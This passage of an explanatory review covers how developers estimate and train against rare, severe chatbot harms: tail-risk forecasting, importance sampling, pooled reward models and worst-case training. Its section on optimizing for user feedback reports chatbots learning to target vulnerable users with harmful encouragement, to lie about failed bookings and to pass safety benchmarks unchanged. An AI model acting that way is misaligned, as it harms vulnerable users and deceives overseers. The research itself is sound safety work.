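where w is the social value of doing better on the question, x is how easily effort improves the result, s is how much the result varies by chance, and r is the company's dislike of risk. If the result is precise, the weight equals the social value. The more it depends on luck, the smaller the weight should be, because a cautious company demands a higher reward for effort that may not show up in the score.

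The formula can give little weight to a question about a rare disaster, even if the question has enormous social value, because the result depends heavily on whether the disaster happens to occur during the test. If rs is 99 times x, the question's weight is only 1% of its social value. The developer can avoid this by measuring the harm more precisely, which reduces s.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients separately for a standard collection of multiple-choice tests. They measured social value with a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. A language model matched each test question to the kinds of work it draws on. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by strength, fell on work where respondents welcomed AI in both roles, while 27% to 29% fell on valuable work where they wanted little or no AI. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge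 that workers' preferences leave out safety.

A developer could use severity of harm as the social value instead. The result would still be a weighted average, so it would protect a small group only if the weights were large enough.

### An index of who gets hurt

Records of past incidents are another possible source of weights. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. For each type of harm, they calculated an index meant to measure how concentrated it is among the most severely affected. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical harm at 0.73 and financial harm at 0.51. They conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

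The index doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt. Severity enters only through a ranking of nine groups of people, from artists (1) to the general public (9), with vulnerable groups at 7. The formula then reduces to

index = (average rank of the groups affected − 0.5) / 9

A harm that always falls on the general public scores 0.94, whether it is a nuisance or a death. A harm that falls only on artists scores 0.06, even though it could hardly be more concentrated. The index depends only on the proportions between groups, so version B would also score the same if it ruined one user instead of a hundred.

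Vei and colleagues describe their ranking of the groups as illustrative, and they tested other orders. Randomly swapping neighboring groups up to five times left the order of the harms almost unchanged. But if any ranking is allowed, the score for political and economic harm can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. They also prove that their index and an older one from cybersecurity are linear functions of each other, so the close match between the two, which they treat as confirmation, had to occur. The index is a reasonable summary of which groups appear in the database, but a developer cannot get L from it.

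### No failures in n tests

These methods all re-score cases that somebody has already found. A harm that never occurs during a test has no score, so no aggregation rule can give it any weight.

A clean test still tells us something about how common the harm could be. Let q be the true probability of failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

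(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 901 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 300. Version B ruins one user in 10,000, which is 33 times rarer, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about harm that rare. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. A single failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, so a reader cannot easily tell "no failures in 100 tests" from "no failures in 100,000".

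Suppose a developer tries version B on 901 randomly chosen users. The chance that they include at least one of the hundred victims is

1 − 0.9999⁹⁰¹ ≈ 9%

In the other 91% of trials, everyone in the sample is at 51. Version B then ranks higher under every rule, even maximin, which would rank it lower on the full data. A single victim in the sample is one person in 901, about eleven times the true share. CVaR at 5% then gives B about 49.9 and ranks version A higher, although on the full million it gives B 50.9 and ranks B higher. With so small a sample, luck affects the decision more than the choice between these rules does.

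Small tail shares need large samples. A developer who wants at least 50 cases in the tail when using CVaR at 0.1% must test at least 50,000 users. Resampling a smaller set of tests is not a substitute. Abhishek and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the same 901 prompts 10,000 times. This shows how much the result depends on the prompts they have, but it cannot reveal a failure that none of those prompts triggered.

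Real use quickly exceeds any test of this size. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That averages one harmful reply a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Ruling out a higher rate with the 3/n rule would require three million tests with no harmful reply, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer tests.

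### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. A test that collects one reply per query records only whether that reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's probability of getting a harmful reply. Two queries that both got harmless replies may have probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred, and the latter is high enough to cause concern.

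Their method forecasts how high the worst probability will be among many more queries than the test contained. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful reply for each test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
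4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. For a wide class of distributions, the far tail takes approximately this form.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have a probability p of at least one in a million of getting a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in a thousand. Between these two points, −log p halves. If the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The highest p is then forecast to be about 3% among 10,000 queries and 18% among 100,000, even though every reply in the test may have been harmless.

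Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may decide to launch a model based on them.

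The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. A forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which ten the test happened to include. Such a forecast is a valuable warning that a risk may grow with use, but a developer shouldn't treat it as a precise value of p.

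In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts remained accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether more than half of the replies to the worst query would contain a key term.

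The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will often resemble future use, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries. When the line is extended that far, a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the forecast.

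### Sampling where the harm is

Drawing thousands of replies to every query is expensive, but drawing only one can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had gone through safety training, without any tricks to get around it. They first collected one reply per request, always taking the most likely next word, and then 10,000 replies with the usual randomness:

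| Model | Requests with a harmful first reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B does no worse than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but does worse after about 1,000.

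The 74% is the share of requests that produced any harmful reply, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries, so the figure could be high even if nearly every reply were harmless. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge model that labels the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm, even for a perfectly safe model. The probability of a harmful reply to each request is more informative than the 74%, and Angell and colleagues estimate it with importance sampling.

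Importance sampling draws replies from a substitute distribution in which harmful ones are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Let P(reply) be the probability that the real model gives a certain reply, and Q(reply) the probability under the substitute. The estimate is

p ≈ average over the sampled replies of [ P(reply)/Q(reply) × harm ]

where harm is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. A reply that is 2,000 times as likely under the substitute as under the real model counts for only 1/2,000.

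Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the substitute gives one in five. A sample of 500 replies from the real model has about a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply, while 500 from the substitute would contain about 100. If each of those 100 has a weight of 1/2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the real model's rate of 0.0001.

The correction works for any substitute that can produce every harmful reply the real model can. The number of samples needed depends on how well the two distributions match. Ideally, the substitute would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the real model does. If it mostly produces harmful replies that the real model would almost never give, nearly all the samples have negligible weights and a few rare ones dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a substitute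 that stays close to the real model.

They checked the results against direct estimates from 10,000 replies per request. Importance sampling generally matched these with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The direct estimates are rough for the rarest harms, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the bad replies were rarest.

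Because their estimates required less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites raised the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, in one case from 0.02% to 45%. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, however many replies the developer samples.

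The two methods complement each other. Jones and colleagues need a probability for each query, and they suggested importance sampling as a way to get it with less computation. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They put 30% of the rewritten requests in a test set and predicted the worst probability among the other 70% fairly accurately. This is much easier than forecasting for a whole deployment, because both sets came from the same requests and the second was only about twice as large.

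Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of a commercial chatbot usually lack. The experiments covered single replies from small models that do not reason before they answer, so they don't show how well the method works for long conversations. Both methods count each reply as either harmful or harmless, so they can help a developer estimate how often a harm occurs but not its severity, L.

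## Experiments in training on average approval

Developers who train on ratings usually pool them, so the reward model learns from everyone's choices without a record of who made each one. The resulting model generally doesn't estimate how good a reply is for people on average, and it can give a higher score to a reply that is worse on average.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Raters usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then gives each reply a reward r that fits these choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

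chance that reply 1 beats reply 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under the formula, a response with a reward 1 point higher than another's should win 73% of comparisons between them, and one with a reward 3 points higher should win 95%. The formula treats all raters as having the same preferences and any disagreement between them as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters differ. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer to read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

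Suppose 80% of the users are well off, with a well-being of 50 if the reply covers the grant and 51 if it doesn't. The other 20%, the low-income students, are at 50 with the information and 10 without it. Average well-being is 50 with the information and 42.8 without it. But the reply that omits the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, so its reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. The difference in reward would be the same if the low-income students fell only to 49, but then omitting the grant would give the higher average. The same choices can therefore come from two populations whose averages rank the replies in opposite orders. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by their average from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

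With more than two replies, the reward model ranks them by their Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other replies. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the rule favors replies that many people find acceptable over those with a few strong supporters. This can help a minority's favorite win. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order B, A, C and 40% in the order A, C, B. B beats A by 60% to 40%, but A wins every comparison with C, while B wins only 60% of them. A's Borda count is 70% and B's is 60%, so A gets the higher reward. If raters had compared only A and B, B would have gotten the higher reward.

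This effect is far too weak for a harm as rare as version B's. Suppose versions A and B were replies, and the raters also saw extra replies that everyone liked less than A and only the hundred victims liked more than B. A would overtake B only if there were more than 9,998 of these extra replies.

People don't always pick the reply they prefer, and these inconsistencies reveal something about how strong their preferences are. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that pooling different people's choices can still give the wrong answer. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with her own utilities, and a new reply is worth 1 point more than the old one to 70% of people and 3 points less to the other 30%. The new reply lowers average utility by 0.2 points but wins about 53% of the comparisons. If the minority lost 100 points instead of 3, average utility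 would fall by 29.3 points, and the new reply would still win 51%.

Under some further assumptions, Aouad and colleagues show that the reward model weights each person's preferences by the variance of her choices. Someone who always picks the same side has almost no variance, and so almost no weight. Their conclusion that pooling ignores the people who care most goes slightly too far, because under their assumptions the weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference. As a person's preference gets stronger, her influence therefore levels off instead of vanishing.

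Siththaranjan and colleagues also saw the effect of pooling in real data. For half the comparisons in their data set, labelers were asked to choose the more helpful reply, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of the pairs, while one trained on the pooled labels did so in 25.1%. Estimating a range of scores for each reply and judging it by the low end reduced the pooled figure to 13.4%.

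### Getting the average back

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost by pooling people's comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. When utilities range from 0 to 1, distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people pick the reply they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original, as developers usually require.

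An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum of about β/2. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. With only two replies, that mixture is just the majority's favorite, so Nash learning makes the same mistake as RLHF in Aouad and colleagues' example.

Other researchers propose collecting more information from raters. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, suggest recording how long each choice takes. In their model, a rater gathers evidence until it favors one side strongly enough, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. Weighting each choice by a function of its response time recovers the average preference, even if raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. The method worked in simulations and on data from a psychology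 experiment, but standard data sets for training chatbots don't record response times. With long replies, the times would also depend on how fast people read. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for having raters compare three replies at a time instead of two.

Aouad and colleagues' own method, the sign estimator, needs no new data. It trains the reward model to predict which reply most raters prefer, but not how large that majority is. In a test with simulated people, this cut the reward model's disagreement with the average preference from 12% of comparisons to 8%. The proof that it works assumes that people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who loses much more than average, someone else gains much more. Rare, severe harm violates this assumption, as in version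 B, where a hundred people lose 49 points and nobody gains more than one. Even in the example with 70% and 30%, the sign estimator picks the wrong reply.

A perfect correction would only restore the average. That would bring back the Pell Grant information, but the developer would still choose version B over version A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer who knows each person's preferences could instead maximize the average while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

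### When badly served users leave

These methods all assume that the people a chatbot serves badly are still there to rate it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens if they leave. In their model, a developer retrains a system in rounds, each time minimizing the average loss over its current users. The worse the system serves a group, the more of its members leave:

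users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round and lose a share of their users equal to the system's error rate for that group. At an error rate of 10%, a group settles at 10,000 users, because 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive each round. If the error rate rises to 50% for one group and stays at 10% for the other, the first group shrinks to 2,000 users, and its weight in the average falls from a half to a sixth. The next round of training gives less weight to errors on that group, so its error rate can rise further.

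A small imbalance can start this process. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the system must give everyone the same number. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and the loss is the squared distance from what a person wants. If the groups are the same size, the best answer on average is 0, which treats them equally. But if the share of people who stay each round is e^(−loss), any difference in size initially grows by about 10% per round, and the answer drifts towards what the larger group wants. In a simulated classification task, two groups started with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, but in most runs accuracy for one of them dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

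Hashimoto and colleagues also collected feedback from 1,000 online workers. Each worker used an autocomplete system to retype ten tweets, in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate repeated training. For African-American English, training on the average led to a median satisfaction of 3.7 out of 5, and about 70% of users stayed each round. An alternative that limits the loss of any sufficiently large group raised these figures to 4.0 and 85%, while the other group did slightly worse. If new users arrive at a constant rate, keeping 85% of users sustains a group twice as large as keeping 70%. However, the study only simulated the retraining, and workers who said they would stop using the system might not actually have left.

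In the running example, if the hundred victims stop using the chatbot, the remaining users are all at 51. The average rises from 50.995 to 51, and CVaR rises to 51 at any tail share. To keep the victims in the calculation, the developer would have to follow up with everyone who received the update, including people who have since left.

### When 2% of users reward harmful advice

Other users stay and approve of what harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. In their main experiment, it acted as a therapist for simulated users with problems such as drinking, gambling or an urge to steal. Another language model had written the users' descriptions,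 which gave their age, job, history and character traits. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a batch of users.
2. A language model playing each user rates the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The conversations in the top sixteenth count as thumbs up, and those in the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely.

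Williams and colleagues call some users "gameable". These users want an excuse to continue their harmful behavior and give high ratings to a chatbot that provides one. Their descriptions suggest they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot, while the other users' suggest they make their own decisions.

When every user was gameable, the chatbot began within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft. In other experiments, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. When only 2% of the users in the therapy experiment were gameable, it learned to encourage those users' harmful behavior while still giving the others appropriate advice. Given two user descriptions that differed only in character traits, the trained chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the gameable user and sound advice to the other. The effect didn't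 depend on describing users as gullible.

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and toxic language. Such tests rarely include the cues that set off the harmful behavior.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking at all.

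### Why higher ratings can mean more harm

Suppose sound advice gets a rating of 8 from most users and 5 from gameable ones, while harmful encouragement gets 2 from most users and 9 from gameable ones. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot's possible strategies score as follows:

| Strategy | Average rating | CVaR of ratings at 2% | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.94 | 5 | 5 |
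| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 | 2 | 2 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8.02 | 8 | 8 |

A chatbot that cannot tell gameable users from the rest has to treat everyone alike, and sound advice then gets the higher average rating unless more than 60% of users are gameable. If the chatbot can tell them apart, it can give each group the reply that group rates highest. Targeting the gameable users then raises the average however few of them there are, though the gain is smaller when the group is smaller.

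With these ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating whenever the user is more than 60% likely to be gameable, so the chatbot doesn't need to identify gameable users perfectly. But if only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability above 60%. The character traits in the experiment could easily be that informative, while real conversations may contain weaker cues. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge its answers, so it cannot target them individually.

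Replacing the average with a rule that protects the worst-off makes the problem worse. When everyone gets sound advice, the gameable users give the lowest ratings, so CVaR and maximin treat them as the worst-off. Targeting them raises the average by only 0.08 points, but it raises CVaR at 2% and the lowest rating by 3 points each. A prioritarian rule also ranks targeting above sound advice for everyone, because targeting raises the lowest ratings and lowers none. Any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must give the same ranking if it treats ratings as well-being.

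A different aggregation rule therefore helps only if the developer also measures harm. Suppose the targeted 2% end at a well-being of 1 and everyone else at 51. The average is then 50, below version A's 50.5, so the developer would reject the targeting chatbot even when using the plain average. If only one user in 10,000 were a target, the targeting chatbot would again have the higher average, and the developer would need both a measure of harm and a rule that gives harm extra weight.

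The measure of harm has to come from something other than the user's approval, such as a judge who reads the conversation or a later check on how the user is doing. Williams and colleagues found that language models could recognize the harmful replies in the therapy and political experiments but often missed subtler manipulation.

### Simulated users and small models

The main weakness of the 2% experiment is that a language model played the users. The experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many real people do so. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for their result to matter. They also found harmful behavior after training three Gemma-2 models, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is still small compared with the leading commercial models.

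The selection of training examples may also have magnified the effect. Each batch had 160 conversations, and the ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up. When 2% of users are gameable, a batch includes about three of them on average. If all three of their conversations ranked in the top ten, they would supply 30% of the positive examples, or about 15 times their share of users. Real thumbs-up clicks could be similarly concentrated if it is mainly people who love a reply who click, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

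*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the experiments for eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its training method compares several replies to the same user, so it can only reinforce harmful replies that the model already gives that user. Half the users were gameable, so the study doesn't test whether a model would target a group as small as 2%.

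In the therapy experiment, larger models did less harm to gameable users, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But when users asked a general chatbot for advice or discussed politics, larger models did more harm, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to the cues each experiment gave the model. In the therapy experiment, the instructions cast the model as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded with more caution. In the advice experiment, the model had to infer from a user's tone that they wanted approval, and larger models seemed better at exploiting that cue. When the researchers added the therapist role and explicit user descriptions to the advice experiment and removed the differences in tone, the correlation moved close to that of the therapy experiment.

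Safety training accounted for much of the protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did about as much harm in the therapy experiment as the smallest chat models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test predicted this well in the advice experiment but not in the therapy one. These correlations come from only eleven models, mostly from older families, so they are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

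*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report by a team that runs chatbots for the public, provides some evidence about real feedback. The team trained models to predict users' thumbs-up clicks and found the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, and rarely clicked after a useful clarifying question, so the predictions favored flattery and long answers. This shows that real approval can reward the wrong behavior, though not that it leads a chatbot to harm a vulnerable minority. The team now uses the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

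## Experiments in training against the worst outcomes

Even a developer with a better measure than clicks has to decide how training should use the scores. Most methods raise the average score. Some researchers have instead trained models to improve the lowest scores, first for groups they had labeled in advance and later for whichever replies scored worst.

### The worst-off group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied maximin to groups of training examples. Their objective, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), is

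minimize the highest average loss in any group

The developer must know which group each training example belongs to, though the finished model doesn't need this information. One of the three data sets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photos pasted onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water, so a classifier can score well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. The other two data sets were used for recognizing hair color in celebrity photos (CelebA) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI).

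| Test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO stopped early, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO stopped early, average | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |

With standard settings, group DRO barely helped on two of the three tasks. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so no group has a high training loss left to reduce, and the errors appear only on new examples. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights prevents this fit, and the choice of objective then matters. Average accuracy fell by one to four points compared with full ordinary training.

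A chatbot could therefore learn the right reply to every known victim's conversation and still fail the next victim. Small groups are most at risk of this failure. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group, but by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding a margin of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With version B's hundred victims and 999,900 other users, the victims' margin would be about 100 times as large as the other users' margin.

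### Finding the groups from their ratings

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the same idea to language models without group labels. Their method starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. The language model then trains on

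maximize [ the lowest average reward in any group − a penalty for drifting from the original model ]

In each round, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that reward. *MPO* (2025) points out that this is the same as maximizing a weighted average of the groups' rewards, using the weights that make that average lowest.

GPT-4 simulated the raters in the main experiment. A reward model shared by two groups of equal size predicted each group's choices about 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. Across three pairs of groups, models trained on the unbalanced pooled ratings won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while models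 trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%. MaxMin-RLHF did not lower the majority's win rates. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The groups differed in taste, and nobody in them was harmed. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive movie reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short positive review could satisfy both. The clustering test was also easy, with 60 raters in two equal groups. The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and 100 harmed users in a million would be unlikely to get their own reward model.

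Taking the minimum has a deeper problem, which is that the Bradley–Terry formula determines only differences between rewards. Adding 10 points to every reward in one group's model would leave all its predictions unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst-off. Maximin requires levels of well-being that can be compared across groups, and these cannot be inferred from choices between replies.

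### Learning from the lowest scores

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, dispensed with groups and used CVaR, the average over the worst share of cases. Each round of their training has three steps:

1. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts, and a fixed reward model scores them.
2. The method keeps only the replies with the lowest scores.
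3. An ordinary reinforcement learning update uses those replies and ignores the rest.

A model that trains only on its failures from the start may never learn what a good reply looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model trained on good examples, use the full batch at first, and gradually reduce it to a chosen share of the worst-scoring replies. In the settings they compare for one task, that share is 20% to 40%, and they reach it after 95% of training.

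The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to finish movie reviews positively and online comments politely. For the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score (higher is better) was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Results varied considerably between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on the two toxicity tasks were clearer. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

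The drawbacks were moderate. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews. The average training return, which includes the penalty for drifting from the original model, fell below that of ordinary RLHF. Smaller tail shares gave higher rewards but also higher perplexity.

These scores are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst replies were. A model could improve its average while still giving a few terrible answers.

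### Why the tail teaches slowly

With a tail share of 1%, about 99 of every 100 replies contribute no gradient, the signal used to adjust the model, so a batch of 500 replies provides about five useful ones. The developer can generate 100 times as many replies, which takes far more compute, or accept very noisy updates. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers trained this way perform worse because so few examples contribute. One remedy is to give all the other examples a small weight, which amounts to mixing CVaR with the average.

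Ordinary training also misses rare failures, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. If the model gives a bad reply once in 10,000 replies, a run of 100,000 includes about ten. Once the rate has fallen to one in a million, the next 100,000 replies have only about a 10% chance of including any.

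Zhao and colleagues train a second model to produce the replies that the first should avoid. Its target is to give each reply a probability proportional to

the first model's probability of the reply × e^(−β × reward)

Suppose good replies have a reward of 5, bad ones −5, and the first model gives a bad reply once in 10,000 times. With β = 1, a second model that perfectly matched this target would give a bad reply 69% of the time. Each training step then combines an ordinary update, which raises the average reward, with one that lowers the first model's probability of giving the bad replies. Angell and colleagues use a similar idea to measure rare failures, but they get their unsafe model by steering the original model's internal activations.

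In a toy test, a small model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Under ordinary training, this probability soon stopped falling much, but with the second model it kept falling to a far lower level. Average reward was nearly the same in both cases.

Two larger tests used 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad replies, and models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. The new method produced fewer very low-scoring replies for a given average return, mainly in the range where such replies were already rare. It also seemed to resist automated attacks better, though Zhao and colleagues tried attacks on only ten prompts.

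The method takes about twice as much computation per step, so in the main comparison the first model got half as many updates as the models trained by other methods. This made little difference because training had nearly converged. In settings where the model was still improving, ordinary training with twice the updates performed better. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if the starting model is already well behaved, the second model may have too few failures to learn from. A company trying to remove the last rare harms would be in this situation. The second model is harmful by design, so the developer must keep it from leaking.

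### False alarms in the tail

Finding more low-scoring replies helps only if the scores are right. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is severely harmful, and the reward model mistakenly gives its lowest scores to one harmless reply in a hundred. Among 10,000 replies, the worst-scoring 1% then consists of about 99 false alarms and at most one real case. The false alarms have about 1% of the weight in a plain average but about 99% under CVaR at 1%, so the model being trained mostly learns to avoid harmless replies that the reward model scores too low.

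Li and colleagues call outliers one of the key risks of worst-case training. They propose weighting each example by how much learning from it would help the worst-scoring examples as a group, because the model can learn nothing from an example even when its loss is large. They also offer a version that removes suspected outliers. This is dangerous when harms are rare, because one badly harmed user among 10,000 satisfied ones can look exactly like a labeling error, and the filter may remove both. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the flagged cases, which is practical for a hundred conversations but not for every batch in a training run.

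### A limit on harm

The methods so far put everything into one reward. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It then solves

maximize average reward, provided that average cost ≤ τ

where τ is a limit that the developer sets. The familiar problem returns inside the limit. If τ is −10 and 9,999 of 10,000 replies have a cost of −10.01, the remaining reply may have a cost of almost 90.

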